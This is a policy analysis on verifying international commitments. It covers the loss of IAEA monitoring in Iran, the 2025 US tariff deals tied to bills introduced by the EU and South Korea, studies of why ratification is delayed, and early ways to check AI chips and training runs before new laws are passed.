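Iran began dropping its commitments a year after the United States withdrew from the deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) recounts that Iran did so step by step from 8 May 2019, and that it stopped carrying them out altogether on 23 February 2021. The Additional Protocol was among the last commitments it dropped. Inspectors therefore kept their wider access for 21 months while Iran abandoned other parts of the deal, so foreign governments could use the agency's measurements to learn how far Iran had gone.

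On 2 December 2020, the Guardian Council, which reviews Iranian legislation, gave final approval to a law passed by parliament that required the government to expand enrichment and restrict inspections. NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program* gives the full text in English. Article 6 required the government to stop all inspections beyond those required by the 1974 agreement after two months unless the other parties restored normal banking relations and fully removed the obstacles to Iran's oil exports. Officials who refused to carry out the law faced criminal penalties.

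The law was public and had a deadline, so it gave foreign governments some warning. But its conditions were probably impossible to meet in two months, especially as the United States was in a presidential transition for part of that time. Iran's letter to the agency, dated 15 February (IAEA, 2021), gave eight days' notice that it would stop eight sets of measures, including the Protocol.

Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano, flew to Tehran and negotiated a stopgap under which Iran would keep to its 1974 agreement and the agency would continue "necessary" monitoring for up to three months. The Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, reported that Iran's parliament filed a legal complaint calling even this a "clear violation of the law". According to Iran Watch's *Envoy Highlights Three-Month Moratorium to Stop Voluntary Acceptance of IAEA Additional Protocol*, Iran's envoy said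 the agency would receive the recordings only if the United States lifted its sanctions and Iran resumed its commitments. Otherwise, Iran would delete them.

Iran continued to let the agency service its equipment every three months but kept the data under seal inside the country. This stopgap could have preserved the evidence if diplomats had revived the deal quickly. However, the IAEA (2022) reported that an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj in June 2021 damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data.

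In June 2022, the agency's board passed a resolution criticising Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing equipment, including 27 cameras, that Grossi described as "basically all" the extra monitoring equipment installed under the deal, according to BusinessLIVE's *IAEA warns of ‘fatal blow’ to nuclear deal as Iran removes cameras* (2022). He gave negotiators three to four weeks to restore at least some of it before the agency lost the ability to piece together Iran's most important nuclear activities, but they failed to do so.

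### Why a gap in monitoring stays a gap

Inspectors lost what they call "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of an item or a stock since they last verified it. To maintain that record, they count the items, seal the store or point a camera at the workshop, and return later to check that any changes match the record. If the seal breaks or the camera stops recording, they can still count what is there, but they no longer know what happened between visits.

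Suppose inspectors count 1,000 centrifuge rotors before losing access, and when they return five years later Iran shows them 3,000. Iran may have made 2,000 more and shown them all, or made 4,000 more and hidden half of them elsewhere. The inspectors could not tell which from the count. Purchase records, factory logs and interviews might narrow the range, but most of this evidence would come from the government under inspection, which would have had five years to alter its records if it had hidden rotors.

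In 2025 the IAEA judged that it would not be able to restore continuity of knowledge for Iran's centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water or uranium ore concentrate. Its inspectors had counted centrifuge parts as one of their first tasks under the deal, but by 2025 that count was of little use for estimating how many Iran had.

The agency also lost continuity of knowledge about enriched uranium after June 2025. It called for urgent action to address this but did not call the loss permanent. One reason may be that it has a recent figure for comparison. It estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, on 13 June 2025, and had verified 432.9 kg of that. If inspectors returned and found only 300 kg, they would know that a large amount was still unaccounted for. However, bombing may have scattered or buried some of the material, and further enrichment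 would change the quantities.

AI chips resemble the centrifuge rotors more than the uranium. They are small, companies keep making and moving them, and an inspector who had missed two years of deliveries could not tell from one full data centre how many chips were elsewhere. Iran could threaten to delete its recordings because it kept them on its own territory, whereas the nuclear test ban's monitoring stations send their data to Vienna. An AI agreement could likewise require chip counts to be sent abroad, at least in encrypted form, so that a government that withdrew could stop new data but not destroy the old.

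### War and a second law

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and later withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, eight days after the fighting ended, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency until the Supreme National Security Council found that certain conditions had been met.

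This law went further than the one from 2020 because it affected the safeguards agreement in force since 1974. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) records Grossi's position that Iran could not suspend that agreement under any circumstances. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It was therefore relying on the attacks as well as its own statute, which could not have excused a breach by itself.

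Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo that September on how inspections could restart. Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's compliance. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspectors again had to stop.

They have since returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September. In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency urged "incremental steps" towards wider access and concluded that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. Two days after the report, deputy foreign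 minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was over for good, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

The agency still monitors the sites from outside with commercial satellite images. Grossi told the Security Council in October that it had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025. Early in 2026 the agency saw trucks at a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, but satellite images can't show whether the uranium inside has moved.

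### Would ratification have held?

The case for provisional access is that it gave governments five years of evidence they would otherwise have lacked. If they had insisted on ratification first, inspectors might have had no access under the Protocol, which Iran has never ratified. The evidence was also cheap to collect. In 2025 the IAEA put the cost of applying the Protocol and checking the deal at €10.4 million a year, about a thirteenth of what the test ban organisation spends.

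Critics of the arrangement can point to how easily it ended. To stop the inspections, parliament only had to order the government to end a practice that both had always described as voluntary, which did not require breaking a ratified treaty. The access ended just when Iran was expanding its enrichment and outsiders most needed to see its workshops.

Iran stopped some inspections in 2021 and kept others, and the difference between them is the best evidence that ratification matters. Its 2020 law ended inspections "beyond the Safeguards Agreement" but left that agreement, which Iran had ratified, in place. The IAEA's record of its last checks shows the law's effect.

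| What inspectors checked | Last verified |
|---|---|
| Additional Protocol measures | February 2021 |
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 |
| Heavy water production | February 2021 |
| Uranium stocks and fuels | 17 May 2025 |
| Enrichment at Fordow | 10 June 2025 |

Inspectors kept their access to the enrichment plants for four more years under the ratified 1974 agreement, until the war ended it. This doesn't prove that a ratified Protocol would have lasted as long, because it would have been far more intrusive and parliament would have had more reason to attack it. In 2021 Iran also stopped applying a rule that requires early notice of plans for new nuclear facilities, although the IAEA considers the rule a legal obligation under the 1974 agreement. In June 2025, before the war, the IAEA's board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared sites amounted to non-compliance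 with that agreement.

Ratification does not prevent a state from withdrawing either. In spring 2026 Iranian legislators introduced a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ratified treaty on which the 1974 agreement is based, and to revoke the 2015 law on the deal, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. In November the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament would urgently pass such a law once the country's leadership decided to withdraw, the Bulgarian news site Vesti reported.

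Ratifying the Protocol would also have done nothing to secure the American side of the deal. Trump could leave by executive decision because the sanctions relief rested on presidential waivers, and Congress was not due to receive a request for repeal until 2023. If Congress had repealed the sanctions statutes in 2016, he would have found it harder to restore the same pressure, but not impossible, since presidents had imposed some of the sanctions by executive order. Ratification in Tehran would probably have made the Protocol slower and harder to abandon. But with sanctions back, Iran's parliament would have had the same grievance, and Iran would have been bound by the Protocol after the United States had left the deal.

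## The 2025 tariff deals: concessions tied to the progress of a bill

In 2025 the United States cut its tariffs on European and South Korean cars because the EU and South Korea had each introduced a bill, without waiting for either bill to pass. Both deals used a legislative trigger, a clause under which one side's concession begins when the other side reaches a legal milestone. Unlike the Iran deal, which contained separate promises to seek legislation, the tariff deals tied a reward to the first legislative step.

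### The EU: lower car tariffs from August

President Trump and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, reached a political agreement at Turnberry in Scotland on 27 July 2025. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), published on 21 August, sets out the terms. The German Marshall Fund describes it as not legally binding. Since April the United States had charged an extra 25% tariff on European cars. It would cut the total rate to 15% when the EU "formally introduces the necessary legislative proposal" to end its own tariffs on American industrial goods. The cut would probably apply from the first day of the month in which the EU introduced the proposal. The United States "expects" the legislatures to enact the proposal, but the statement sets no deadline for enactment and no penalty for failure.

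The Commission introduced its proposal on 28 August. If it had waited until 1 September, European carmakers would have lost a month of the lower rate. On 24 September the Trump administration confirmed that the 15% rate had begun on 1 August, according to The Star's *US implements EU trade deal, 15% autos tariffs retroactive to Aug 1* (2025). The EU had not yet cut its industrial tariffs, which required the approval of the European Parliament and the Council.

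Parliament stopped work on the proposal twice. It first stopped on 21 January 2026, over Trump's threats to seize Greenland, a Danish territory. Several member states, including France and Germany, had by then suggested possibly using the EU's law against economic coercion, Euronews (2026) reported. Parliament's trade committee restarted work on 4 February after Trump backed down, according to Bloomberg's *EU Unfreezes US Trade Deal After Trump’s Greenland U-Turn* (2026).

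On 20 February the US Supreme Court ruled that the President could not use an emergency powers act to impose tariffs. The committee's chair, Bernd Lange, said in the European Parliament's *EU–US trade legislation* that a key instrument behind the deal was gone, and the committee paused its work again. The car tariffs rested on a different statute, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which covers national security, so the ruling left in place the concession the EU had already received.

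In March, members of the European Parliament tried to reverse the order of the concessions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs advance EU–US trade deal with safety nets against future disputes* (2026) explains that they backed a "sunrise clause", under which the EU would pass the law but American exporters would benefit only once the United States was keeping its own commitments. Xinhua reported that Trump, meanwhile, threatened much higher tariffs if the EU had not carried out the deal by 4 July.

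Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 440 votes to 151, and the Council adopted it on 25 June. Orbitax's *EU Publishes Regulation Implementing Tariff Agreement with U.S* records that the EU published it on 30 June. The law took effect the next day, three days before Trump's deadline. American exporters received their concessions eleven months after European carmakers received theirs.

The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Adjustment of customs duties on the imports of certain goods* (2026), has no sunrise clause. Instead, the Commission can suspend the EU's tariff cuts if the United States fails to carry out the joint statement, or if there is "sufficient indication" that it will fail to do so. The Commission can also suspend the cuts for steel and aluminium goods if, on 31 December 2026, the United States still charges tariffs above 15% on European products made from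 those metals. All the cuts expire at the end of 2029 unless the EU renews them.

### South Korea: a bill, a letter and a threat

South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, including $150 billion in shipbuilding. In return, the United States would lower its tariff on Korean cars from 25% to 15%. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) gives these terms but does not mention a bill. According to The Asia Business Daily, South Korea's trade minister, Kim Jung-kwan, told reporters on 14 November 2025 that the lower car tariff would apply from the first day of the month in which the government's investment bill reached the National Assembly.

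This rule affected the choice of procedure in Seoul. The opposition People Power Party wanted the Assembly to ratify the whole deal. Asia News Network's *Real work begins after South Korea-US fact sheet finalised* reports finance minister Koo Yun-cheol's warning that the longer ratification took, the more the delay could cost. The ruling Democratic Party preferred a special act, which it could submit at once.

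South Korean lawmakers submitted the bill on 26 November. The trade ministry then wrote to the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to notify him of the bill and ask that the new rate be published promptly, according to The Korea Times' *DPK submits bill to establish management body for $350 bil. investment* (2025). Lutnick confirmed the cut on 1 December and gave the bill's introduction as the reason. The official notice, the Federal Register's *Implementing Certain Tariff-Related Elements of the U.S.-Korea Strategic Trade and Investment Deal* (2025), followed on 4 December. It applies the new car tariff from 1 November and the other cuts from 14 November.

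On 26 January 2026, two months after the bill's introduction, Trump wrote on social media that he was raising tariffs on Korean cars, lumber, medicines and other goods from 15% to 25% because, he said, the legislature "hasn't enacted our Historic Trade Agreement, which is their prerogative". Yet South Korea had met the only legislative condition its minister had described. Trump gave no start date, as MNI's *TARIFFS* (2026) noted, and the White House issued no order that evening. When the Assembly passed the act in March, the Korea Economic Institute of America's *The $350 Billion MOU Moves Forward After South Korea Passes Investment Act* (2026) still described the increase as a threat.

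The threat probably sped up the Assembly, and Digital Today also credits it with doing so. The opposition dropped its demand for ratification in February, and one of its leaders said that Korea would suffer under a 25% tariff, according to the Korean broadcaster KBS. The act passed on 12 March by 226 votes to 8, 106 days after the bill was introduced and 45 days after Trump's post.

The bill's passage did not settle what Korea would pay for, or when. A state-backed company to manage the investments opened in June, but officials said then they had not chosen any project, according to The Standard's *South Korea launches company to manage $350 billion US investment pledge*. In August the two governments were still negotiating over the $200 billion outside shipbuilding. By early October, Korea had paid in its first $2.4 billion, less than 1% of the total, for a gas-fired power plant in Texas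 meant to supply AI data centres. Even then, Trump was threatening higher tariffs while pressing Seoul to join a gas project in Alaska, according to Ko (2026), *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists*.

| Step | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Bill introduced | 28 August 2025 | 26 November 2025 |
| United States confirms lower car tariff | 24 September 2025 | 1 December 2025 |
| Lower car tariff counts from | 1 August 2025 | 1 November 2025 |
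| Legislature completes the law | 25 June 2026 | 12 March 2026 |
| Promised benefit begins to reach the United States | 1 July 2026 | By early October 2026 |

### What the introduction of a bill proves

The introduction of a bill is public and dated, so a foreign official can confirm it in minutes. Governments also largely control this step. The Commission writes the EU's legislative proposals, and a governing party with seats in parliament can submit a bill whenever its text is ready. A negotiator can therefore promise that a bill will be introduced without guessing how legislators will vote.

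For the same reason, it is weak evidence of what will happen next. The text may change, as it did in both cases. Korean legislators merged nine bills into the final act, according to The Asia Business Daily. Financial News (2026) reports that the act requires the Assembly's approval for any investment that is not commercially reasonable. The EU's legislators added the expiry date and the steel condition.

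The introduction of a bill would also mean less in the United States than in the EU, because any member of Congress can introduce one, with or without the President's support. If China had promised a concession in return for the introduction of a bill on military AI, Senator Kelly's bills would already have triggered it. An agreement could instead specify a committee's approval or a vote in one chamber, which are harder to obtain but just as easy to confirm.

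Once the United States had cut the car tariffs, it could no longer offer the cut as a reward for passing the laws and could only threaten to reverse it. Threats seem to have worked in Seoul, and the EU finished before 4 July, but Trump's threats over Greenland had also caused one of the European delays. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* points out that a deal enforced by tariff threats could spread the pressure to unrelated disputes.

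### Splitting the reward

The two sides could instead have divided the concession among introduction, passage and enforcement. The United States might have cut the Korean car tariff from 25% to 21% when the bill was before the Assembly, to 18% when the act passed, and to 15% when the first investment arrived. On a $30,000 car, the importer would have saved $1,200 from November, $2,100 from March and $3,000 from about October. Legislators would have known when they voted that passing the act would bring a further tariff cut, and the United States would have had less need to make threats.

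That patience would have left carmakers paying higher tariffs for months because of a dispute they could not settle. The South Korean government might have refused the deal on those terms or asked for a larger final tariff cut. Legislators might also have resented having tariffs openly tied to their vote, although Trump's post made that link anyway.

The later stages also need clear definitions. The arrival of $2.4 billion is easy to confirm, but "enforcement" of an AI licensing law could mean that an agency has opened, that it has hired inspectors or that it has refused a licence. The two sides would have to agree on a definition before signing, and on who judges whether it has been met. Under an executive order cited in the Korean tariff notice, American officials determine whether the conditions for American action have occurred. That leaves little room for abuse when they are checking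 the date of a bill, but much more when they are judging whether another country enforces its law properly. An AI agreement might therefore have an outside body make that determination, as the Iran deal did with the IAEA.

### Concessions that cannot be taken back

A tariff cut works well as an early reward because the government can reverse it, sometimes within a day. The government must still have the legal power to raise the tariff again, as the Supreme Court's ruling showed. If the other side's bill fails, the loss is mostly limited to the duties left uncollected in the meantime.

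Suppose the United States instead let a country buy 100,000 advanced AI chips once its government had introduced a bill to license large training runs. The chips arrive over three months, and then the bill dies in committee. The United States can stop further sales, but the country keeps the chips and can train models on them for years without a licence. If American engineers had also explained to their counterparts how they protect model weights from theft, the United States could not take back that knowledge.

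The EU–US joint statement ties the concession on chips, which is harder to undo than the one on cars, to a later milestone. The EU intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and plans to adopt security requirements in line with those of the United States, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States will "endeavour to facilitate" the exports once those requirements are "in place", so introducing a proposal would not be enough. This is only one clause, and a soft one, since the United States also wants the sales.

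An AI agreement could apply the same principle to each concession.

| Concession | What the giver can take back | Earliest sensible milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tariff | The lower rate on future imports | Introduction of the bill |
| Rented computing in the giver's own data centres | Future access, but not models already trained | Passage, with a small allowance before it |
| Exported chips | Future deliveries only | Enforcement, in small batches |
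| Technical secrets | Nothing | Enforcement, with evidence of actual conduct |

Renting out chips would partly solve the problem, because a government could let foreign customers use chips on its own territory and cut off their access if a bill failed. A customer could still finish a training run and transfer the model to its own country before then, so the computing allowance would have to be too small for the runs that the agreement was meant to control.

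A country that passes a law in return for something easy to withdraw also takes a risk. South Korea passed its act and began to pay, yet still faced new tariff threats. The EU protected itself with a power to suspend its tariff cuts, and legislators asked to pass an AI law might want a similar power. Suspending a tariff cut mainly affects trade, but suspending a licensing law over a dispute between governments would let companies train large models without supervision. Drafters could limit the power to international duties, such as sending chip counts abroad or admitting foreign inspectors, and keep the domestic licensing rules in force.

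## Why national legislation comes late

South Korea's National Assembly took 106 days to pass its investment act, under the threat of higher tariffs. Most governments take much longer to get an international promise through their legislatures. Studies of treaties and EU law show how long this usually takes and help distinguish governments that cannot pass a law from those that do not want to.

### How long governments take

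*Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) studied more than 2,500 bilateral investment treaties, which protect companies from one country when they invest in the other. Both governments ratified about half of these treaties within two years of signing. But at the end of 2005, a quarter of all signed investment treaties, more than 600, were still not in force. Japan had completed all 15 of its treaties and Hungary 56 of its 58, while Brazil had signed 14 and ratified none.

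The range is wider for treaties with many members. *Environmental ratification moves* (2024) compares 51 environmental treaties by the median time states took to ratify them after adoption. The median was 328 days for the Paris Agreement on climate change and 4,812 days, or about 13 years, for a 1997 convention on shared rivers and lakes. These medians exclude states that never ratified, so they understate the delay.

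The United States is slow even with treaties it has signed. *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse, 2015) reports that a multilateral treaty takes about two years on average to reach the Senate and another two to be ratified. A quarter of those the country signs are never ratified. The Senate can move fast when it wants to. In 2003 it approved the admission of new NATO members within about two months of signature.

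Treaties can also pile up in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that a treaty stays pending from one Congress to the next, and that the Foreign Relations Committee may decline to act on it. The political website Legis1 puts the backlog at "dozens". The committee's *Treaties* page lists approved and pending treaties together, so it gives no total for pending ones. In August 2026, the latest action on the page was from January 2025, on a legal assistance treaty with the United Arab Emirates.

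The best figures on late legislation come from the European Commission, which tracks which member states have missed the deadline for writing each EU directive into national law. In December 2025, member states had not completed 1.1% of the national measures due under 1,022 single-market directives, up from 0.8% a year earlier. For the seven directives whose deadlines had fallen in the previous three months, the figure was 61.9%, or about 117 of 189 cases. Overdue directives were 9.7 months late on average, and only 12 were two or more years overdue in any member state.

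So EU governments usually miss the deadline but nearly always pass the law in the end. Governments might have a worse record under an AI treaty, because few treaties have anything comparable to the Commission's power to take a late government to the EU's Court of Justice. The count is also limited because it records what governments have notified, and the Commission separately estimates that they have transposed another 1.1% of directives incorrectly.

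EU member states had until 10 October 2025 to put the Energy Efficiency Directive, which partly deals with data centres, into national law. By June 2026 only six had fully done so, according to Cullen International's *Transposition status of key EU environmental directives* (2026). Seven others had adopted only the provisions on data centres. An AI agreement could also allow adoption in stages, by asking legislatures to pass a short act on reporting chips first and leave the licensing of training runs for a second bill.

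### The two-level game

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) is the usual starting point for explaining these delays. It describes national leaders as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home who must ratify the result. Putnam called the range of agreements that would win approval at home a "win-set", and a deal can last only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

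Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how often foreign inspectors may visit each large data centre. China insists on at least two visits a year to each American site, and the Senate would accept up to four. The negotiators settle on three. Before the vote, AI companies persuade enough senators to allow at most one. No number now satisfies both China and the Senate, although neither country's negotiators have changed their position.

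Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break a deal, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the deal ratified. The two can look identical from abroad, since in both cases the law has not been passed.

Leaders have good reason not to sign agreements they cannot deliver, and many consult widely at home before signing. Haftel and Thompson found that failures to deliver usually surprise the negotiators. They also found that countries with a good record of ratifying tended to ratify later treaties faster, so a government's record gives its partners some idea of how long they will wait.

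A hostile legislature can help a government in negotiations, because the other side may offer more to get the deal approved. But Kelley and Pevehouse warn that if this happens repeatedly, foreign governments may stop believing that the United States will join the agreements it signs.

### Votes, floor time, industry and rivals

Treaties tend to take longer to enter into force when more bodies, which political scientists call veto players, can block them. Haftel and Thompson scored treaties by the legislative approval each one needed. Their model predicted that almost all treaties with minimal hurdles would be in force within five years, compared with about half of those that needed a majority in each of two chambers.

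They also measured broader constraints on the government, including courts and regional authorities. Moving from weak to strong constraints cut the predicted share in force after five years from about 50% to about 25%. The two models give quite different overall levels, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the percentages.

Some treaties stall even when they have enough votes, which veto players do not explain. President Clinton sent the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to the Senate in 1994, and at times more than two-thirds of senators have supported it, yet the Senate has never approved it. Kelley and Pevehouse attribute such delays to the time treaties take, since a few determined opponents can use up days of debate that senators would rather spend on domestic bills. In data going back to 1967, presidents were also less likely to send treaties to the Senate when they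 had more support in Congress, probably because they could use that support to pass laws they valued more.

Industry opposition can matter as much as the number of votes required. If a law imposes large costs on a few companies and spreads its benefits thinly across the public, those companies have the most reason to lobby. Haftel and Thompson give the example of an investment treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 1992. The US Senate approved it quickly, but it stalled in the Russian parliament, where the oil lobby opposed opening the country to foreign ventures, and Russia had still not ratified it almost twenty years later. This is only one case, and their statistical tests do not measure lobbying directly.

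A government may also wait for its rivals to legislate first. If the United States requires licenses for training runs and China does not, American companies bear a cost that their Chinese competitors avoid, and the reverse is true if China goes first. Each government might pass the law if it were sure the other would, but still prefer to go second.

It is hard to show from ratification dates that governments do this. *Environmental ratification moves* classifies states as leaders or followers by whether they ratified before or after the median date, but a follower may have been waiting for others or may just have been slow. However, the paper mentions reports that Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change to gain entry to the World Trade Organization, which suggests that a state holding back can sometimes exchange its ratification for something it wants.

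Haftel and Thompson offer indirect evidence that distrust delays treaties. Their model predicted that pairs of countries that voted most alike at the United Nations would complete their treaties within about 20 months, compared with about 40 months for pairs that voted less alike. The United States and China often vote on opposite sides, so they would probably be among the slower pairs.

### Are late governments unable or unwilling?

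Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments rarely set out to break treaties. They assume that states tend to comply, which they admit nobody can prove, and give three reasons for falling short that they consider more common than deliberate violation.

Ambiguous treaty language is one reason national legislation can come late. Negotiators who cannot settle an issue may cover it with "a formula that can mean what each party wants it to mean". Ministries may then not know what to draft, and opponents can argue that existing law is enough. The "adopt or maintain" clause in the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves room for that argument. Precise wording in very detailed treaties, however, creates loopholes.

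Another reason is lack of capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported how much of the chemicals they used. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries without the technical means to collect the data. Rich countries also have administrative problems. *International Commitments* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the State Department had reported 311 non-treaty agreements and instruments to Congress over 18 months, nearly a third of them late. No legislator had to vote on those reports, so veto players cannot explain the delay.

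The third reason is that large changes take time. A country that is on course to comply can still look non-compliant on a given day, so many treaties include transition periods.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that high compliance proves little, because governments choose which treaties to make. They compare this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and makes no more mistakes than before. The players may not need rehearsals, or they may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments may comply with most treaties because most treaties require little more than they would have done anyway.

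Downs and colleagues define the "depth" of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what a state would have done without it. They illustrate its importance with a model of two countries that each charge a 100% tariff. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short term by cheating while the other complies. The threat that the other side will raise its tariff again for a while deters cheating. Two periods of threatened retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as cuts deepen. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions.

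Some evidence from outside the model supports this. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs reports a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in environmental agreements. This correlation fits the argument but does not prove that enforcement made the deeper agreements possible, since negotiators may add enforcement where they expect trouble.

The two sides disagree less about missing laws than about other failures. Chayes and Chayes write that it is "perhaps appropriate" to hold a state accountable for failing to take the formal legislative steps. They are more lenient toward a state that has passed its law but struggles to enforce it. They also expect governments to tolerate less non-compliance in treaties that affect national security, as an AI treaty might.

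Chayes and Chayes's view suggests that a verifier should respond to a missed deadline by asking what is holding up the bill, clarifying the duty and offering help with drafting, much as the OPCW does for chemical weapons laws. If Downs and colleagues are right, the verifier should also ask what the state gains from the delay, and the other parties should penalize the state, for example by holding back the next delivery of chips.

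Whether to help or penalize a government that is late in passing a law depends largely on the duty involved. If the law is about filing annual reports, the government probably needs help, because it gains little from the delay. Delay is more suspicious when the law would cap training runs, because companies can meanwhile carry on with runs that it would stop. The parties could agree in advance on a period of help, perhaps 90 days, followed by a set penalty. The EU also begins with a formal letter and turns to the Court later, but as of December 2025 its cases against countries that were late in putting directives into national law had already lasted 15.2 months on average, long enough for a company to complete several large training runs.

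### AI laws in 2026

Several of these causes of delay now apply to AI in the United States. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. President Trump, a Republican, must still sign any AI bill unless two-thirds of each house vote to override his veto. A treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which would require votes from both parties.

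Divided government usually causes delay. But if Kelley and Pevehouse are right that treaties take time from a president's domestic agenda, a president who cannot get his domestic bills through Congress gives up less by pursuing one. That could make Trump more willing to submit a treaty, though the Democrats will control the Senate's schedule and may have other priorities.

The change of Congress also resets the legal milestones. Unlike treaties, bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Senator Kelly's two bills on military AI will have to be reintroduced in January if they have not passed by then. A foreign government should not read their lapse as a rejection.

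Another obstacle is the dispute over whether the states may regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. If Congress took up a bill to let inspectors into data centres, companies might ask for a clause overriding state AI laws. Some members who favoured the inspections would then vote against the bill. The House created a similar problem in 1997 by tying the chemical weapons legislation to unrelated sanctions.

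State laws could provide some evidence in the meantime. A California law signed in September 2025 required large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. However, it covered only one state and gave foreign governments no right to see the reports.

AI regulation is a clear case of concentrated costs, since only a few companies train the largest models. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by technology investors and executives, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. But many companies would prefer one federal law to a different one in each state, so their lobbying could speed up a weak federal act while slowing down a strong one.

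A law's requirements can be delayed even after it passes. The EU AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The EU has since postponed the rules. Companies had also lobbied for a delay, so incapacity and reluctance may both have contributed. The postponement did not cover the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for large training runs.

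The postponement could reopen a legislative gap under the Council of Europe's convention, since the EU relies on the AI Act to apply the convention to companies. If the convention entered into force on 1 May 2027, the EU would be bound seven months before the high-risk rules began to apply. The EU could still cite other laws, such as those on data protection. A verifier therefore needs to record when each duty in a law takes effect and keep checking whether the legislature has changed that date.

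### Signs that a government cannot, or will not, pass the law

A verifier can learn more about a missing law from the steps around it.

| Sign | If the government cannot pass the law | If it will not |
|---|---|---|
| Bill introduced | It submits a full text early | It submits nothing, or a bill without the inspection powers |
| Committee time | Its allies seek hearings, and opponents block the bill | Its allies control the timetable and schedule nothing |
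| Budget | It asks for money for inspectors, and the legislature refuses | It never asks |
| Agency staffing | It names a director and borrows staff from other agencies | Posts stay empty although there is money for them |
| Interim orders | It uses the powers it already has | It leaves those powers unused |

Interim orders are probably the best of these signs, because a government can issue them without its legislature. A president who says that Congress is blocking inspections of private data centres can usually still open the government's own computing sites to inspectors, or tell officials to draft the inspection forms. If he does neither, Congress is not the only reason for the delay. The introduction of a bill is the weakest sign, as it was in the tariff deals.

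Suppose two countries both miss a twelve-month deadline for a licensing law. In the first, the government submitted a bill in the third month, requested money for 40 inspectors and opened its own data centres to foreign visitors, but the opposition defeated the bill in the upper house. In the second, the government submitted a bill in the last week, its allies have scheduled no hearing, and the budget contains nothing for inspectors. More time, or a concession that won over some of the opposition, would probably help the first government pass its law. More time would probably not lead the second to pass one unless delay also began to disadvantage it.

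It is harder to tell whether a country is unable or unwilling to pass a law when the executive wants it and the legislature does not. The executive cannot deliver the law alone, but the country as a whole is still refusing to pass it. International law treats inability and unwillingness alike once the obligation is due, and in both cases companies can keep training models without licences. The difference matters mainly for choosing a response, because penalties aimed at a president may do little to change the votes of legislators who want the agreement to fail.

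A government could also fake good faith by introducing bills it expects to lose. Hiring inspectors and opening sites are harder to fake because they cost money and require concessions. Other parties can test a government by offering to pay for lawyers to draft the laws or to train its inspectors. A government that lacks capacity has good reason to accept, so if it keeps refusing without a good explanation, there is probably another reason for the delay.

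## Checking AI chips and training runs before new laws exist

A government that promises to limit AI training may wait years for the law that lets inspectors into private data centres. Other governments can still check a good deal in the meantime. They can photograph large sites by satellite without permission, companies can admit inspectors voluntarily, and a few regulators already have powers over AI developers under laws passed for domestic reasons. Some methods do need a new law, including those that would work on a company that refuses to cooperate.

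### Watching from outside

A large data centre is hard to hide because its chips turn electricity into heat that the building must remove. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how this heat signature weakens as the site shrinks. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips) draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It would fit into about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have such equipment.

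| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite can see | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A site that is difficult to conceal even deliberately | About a month |
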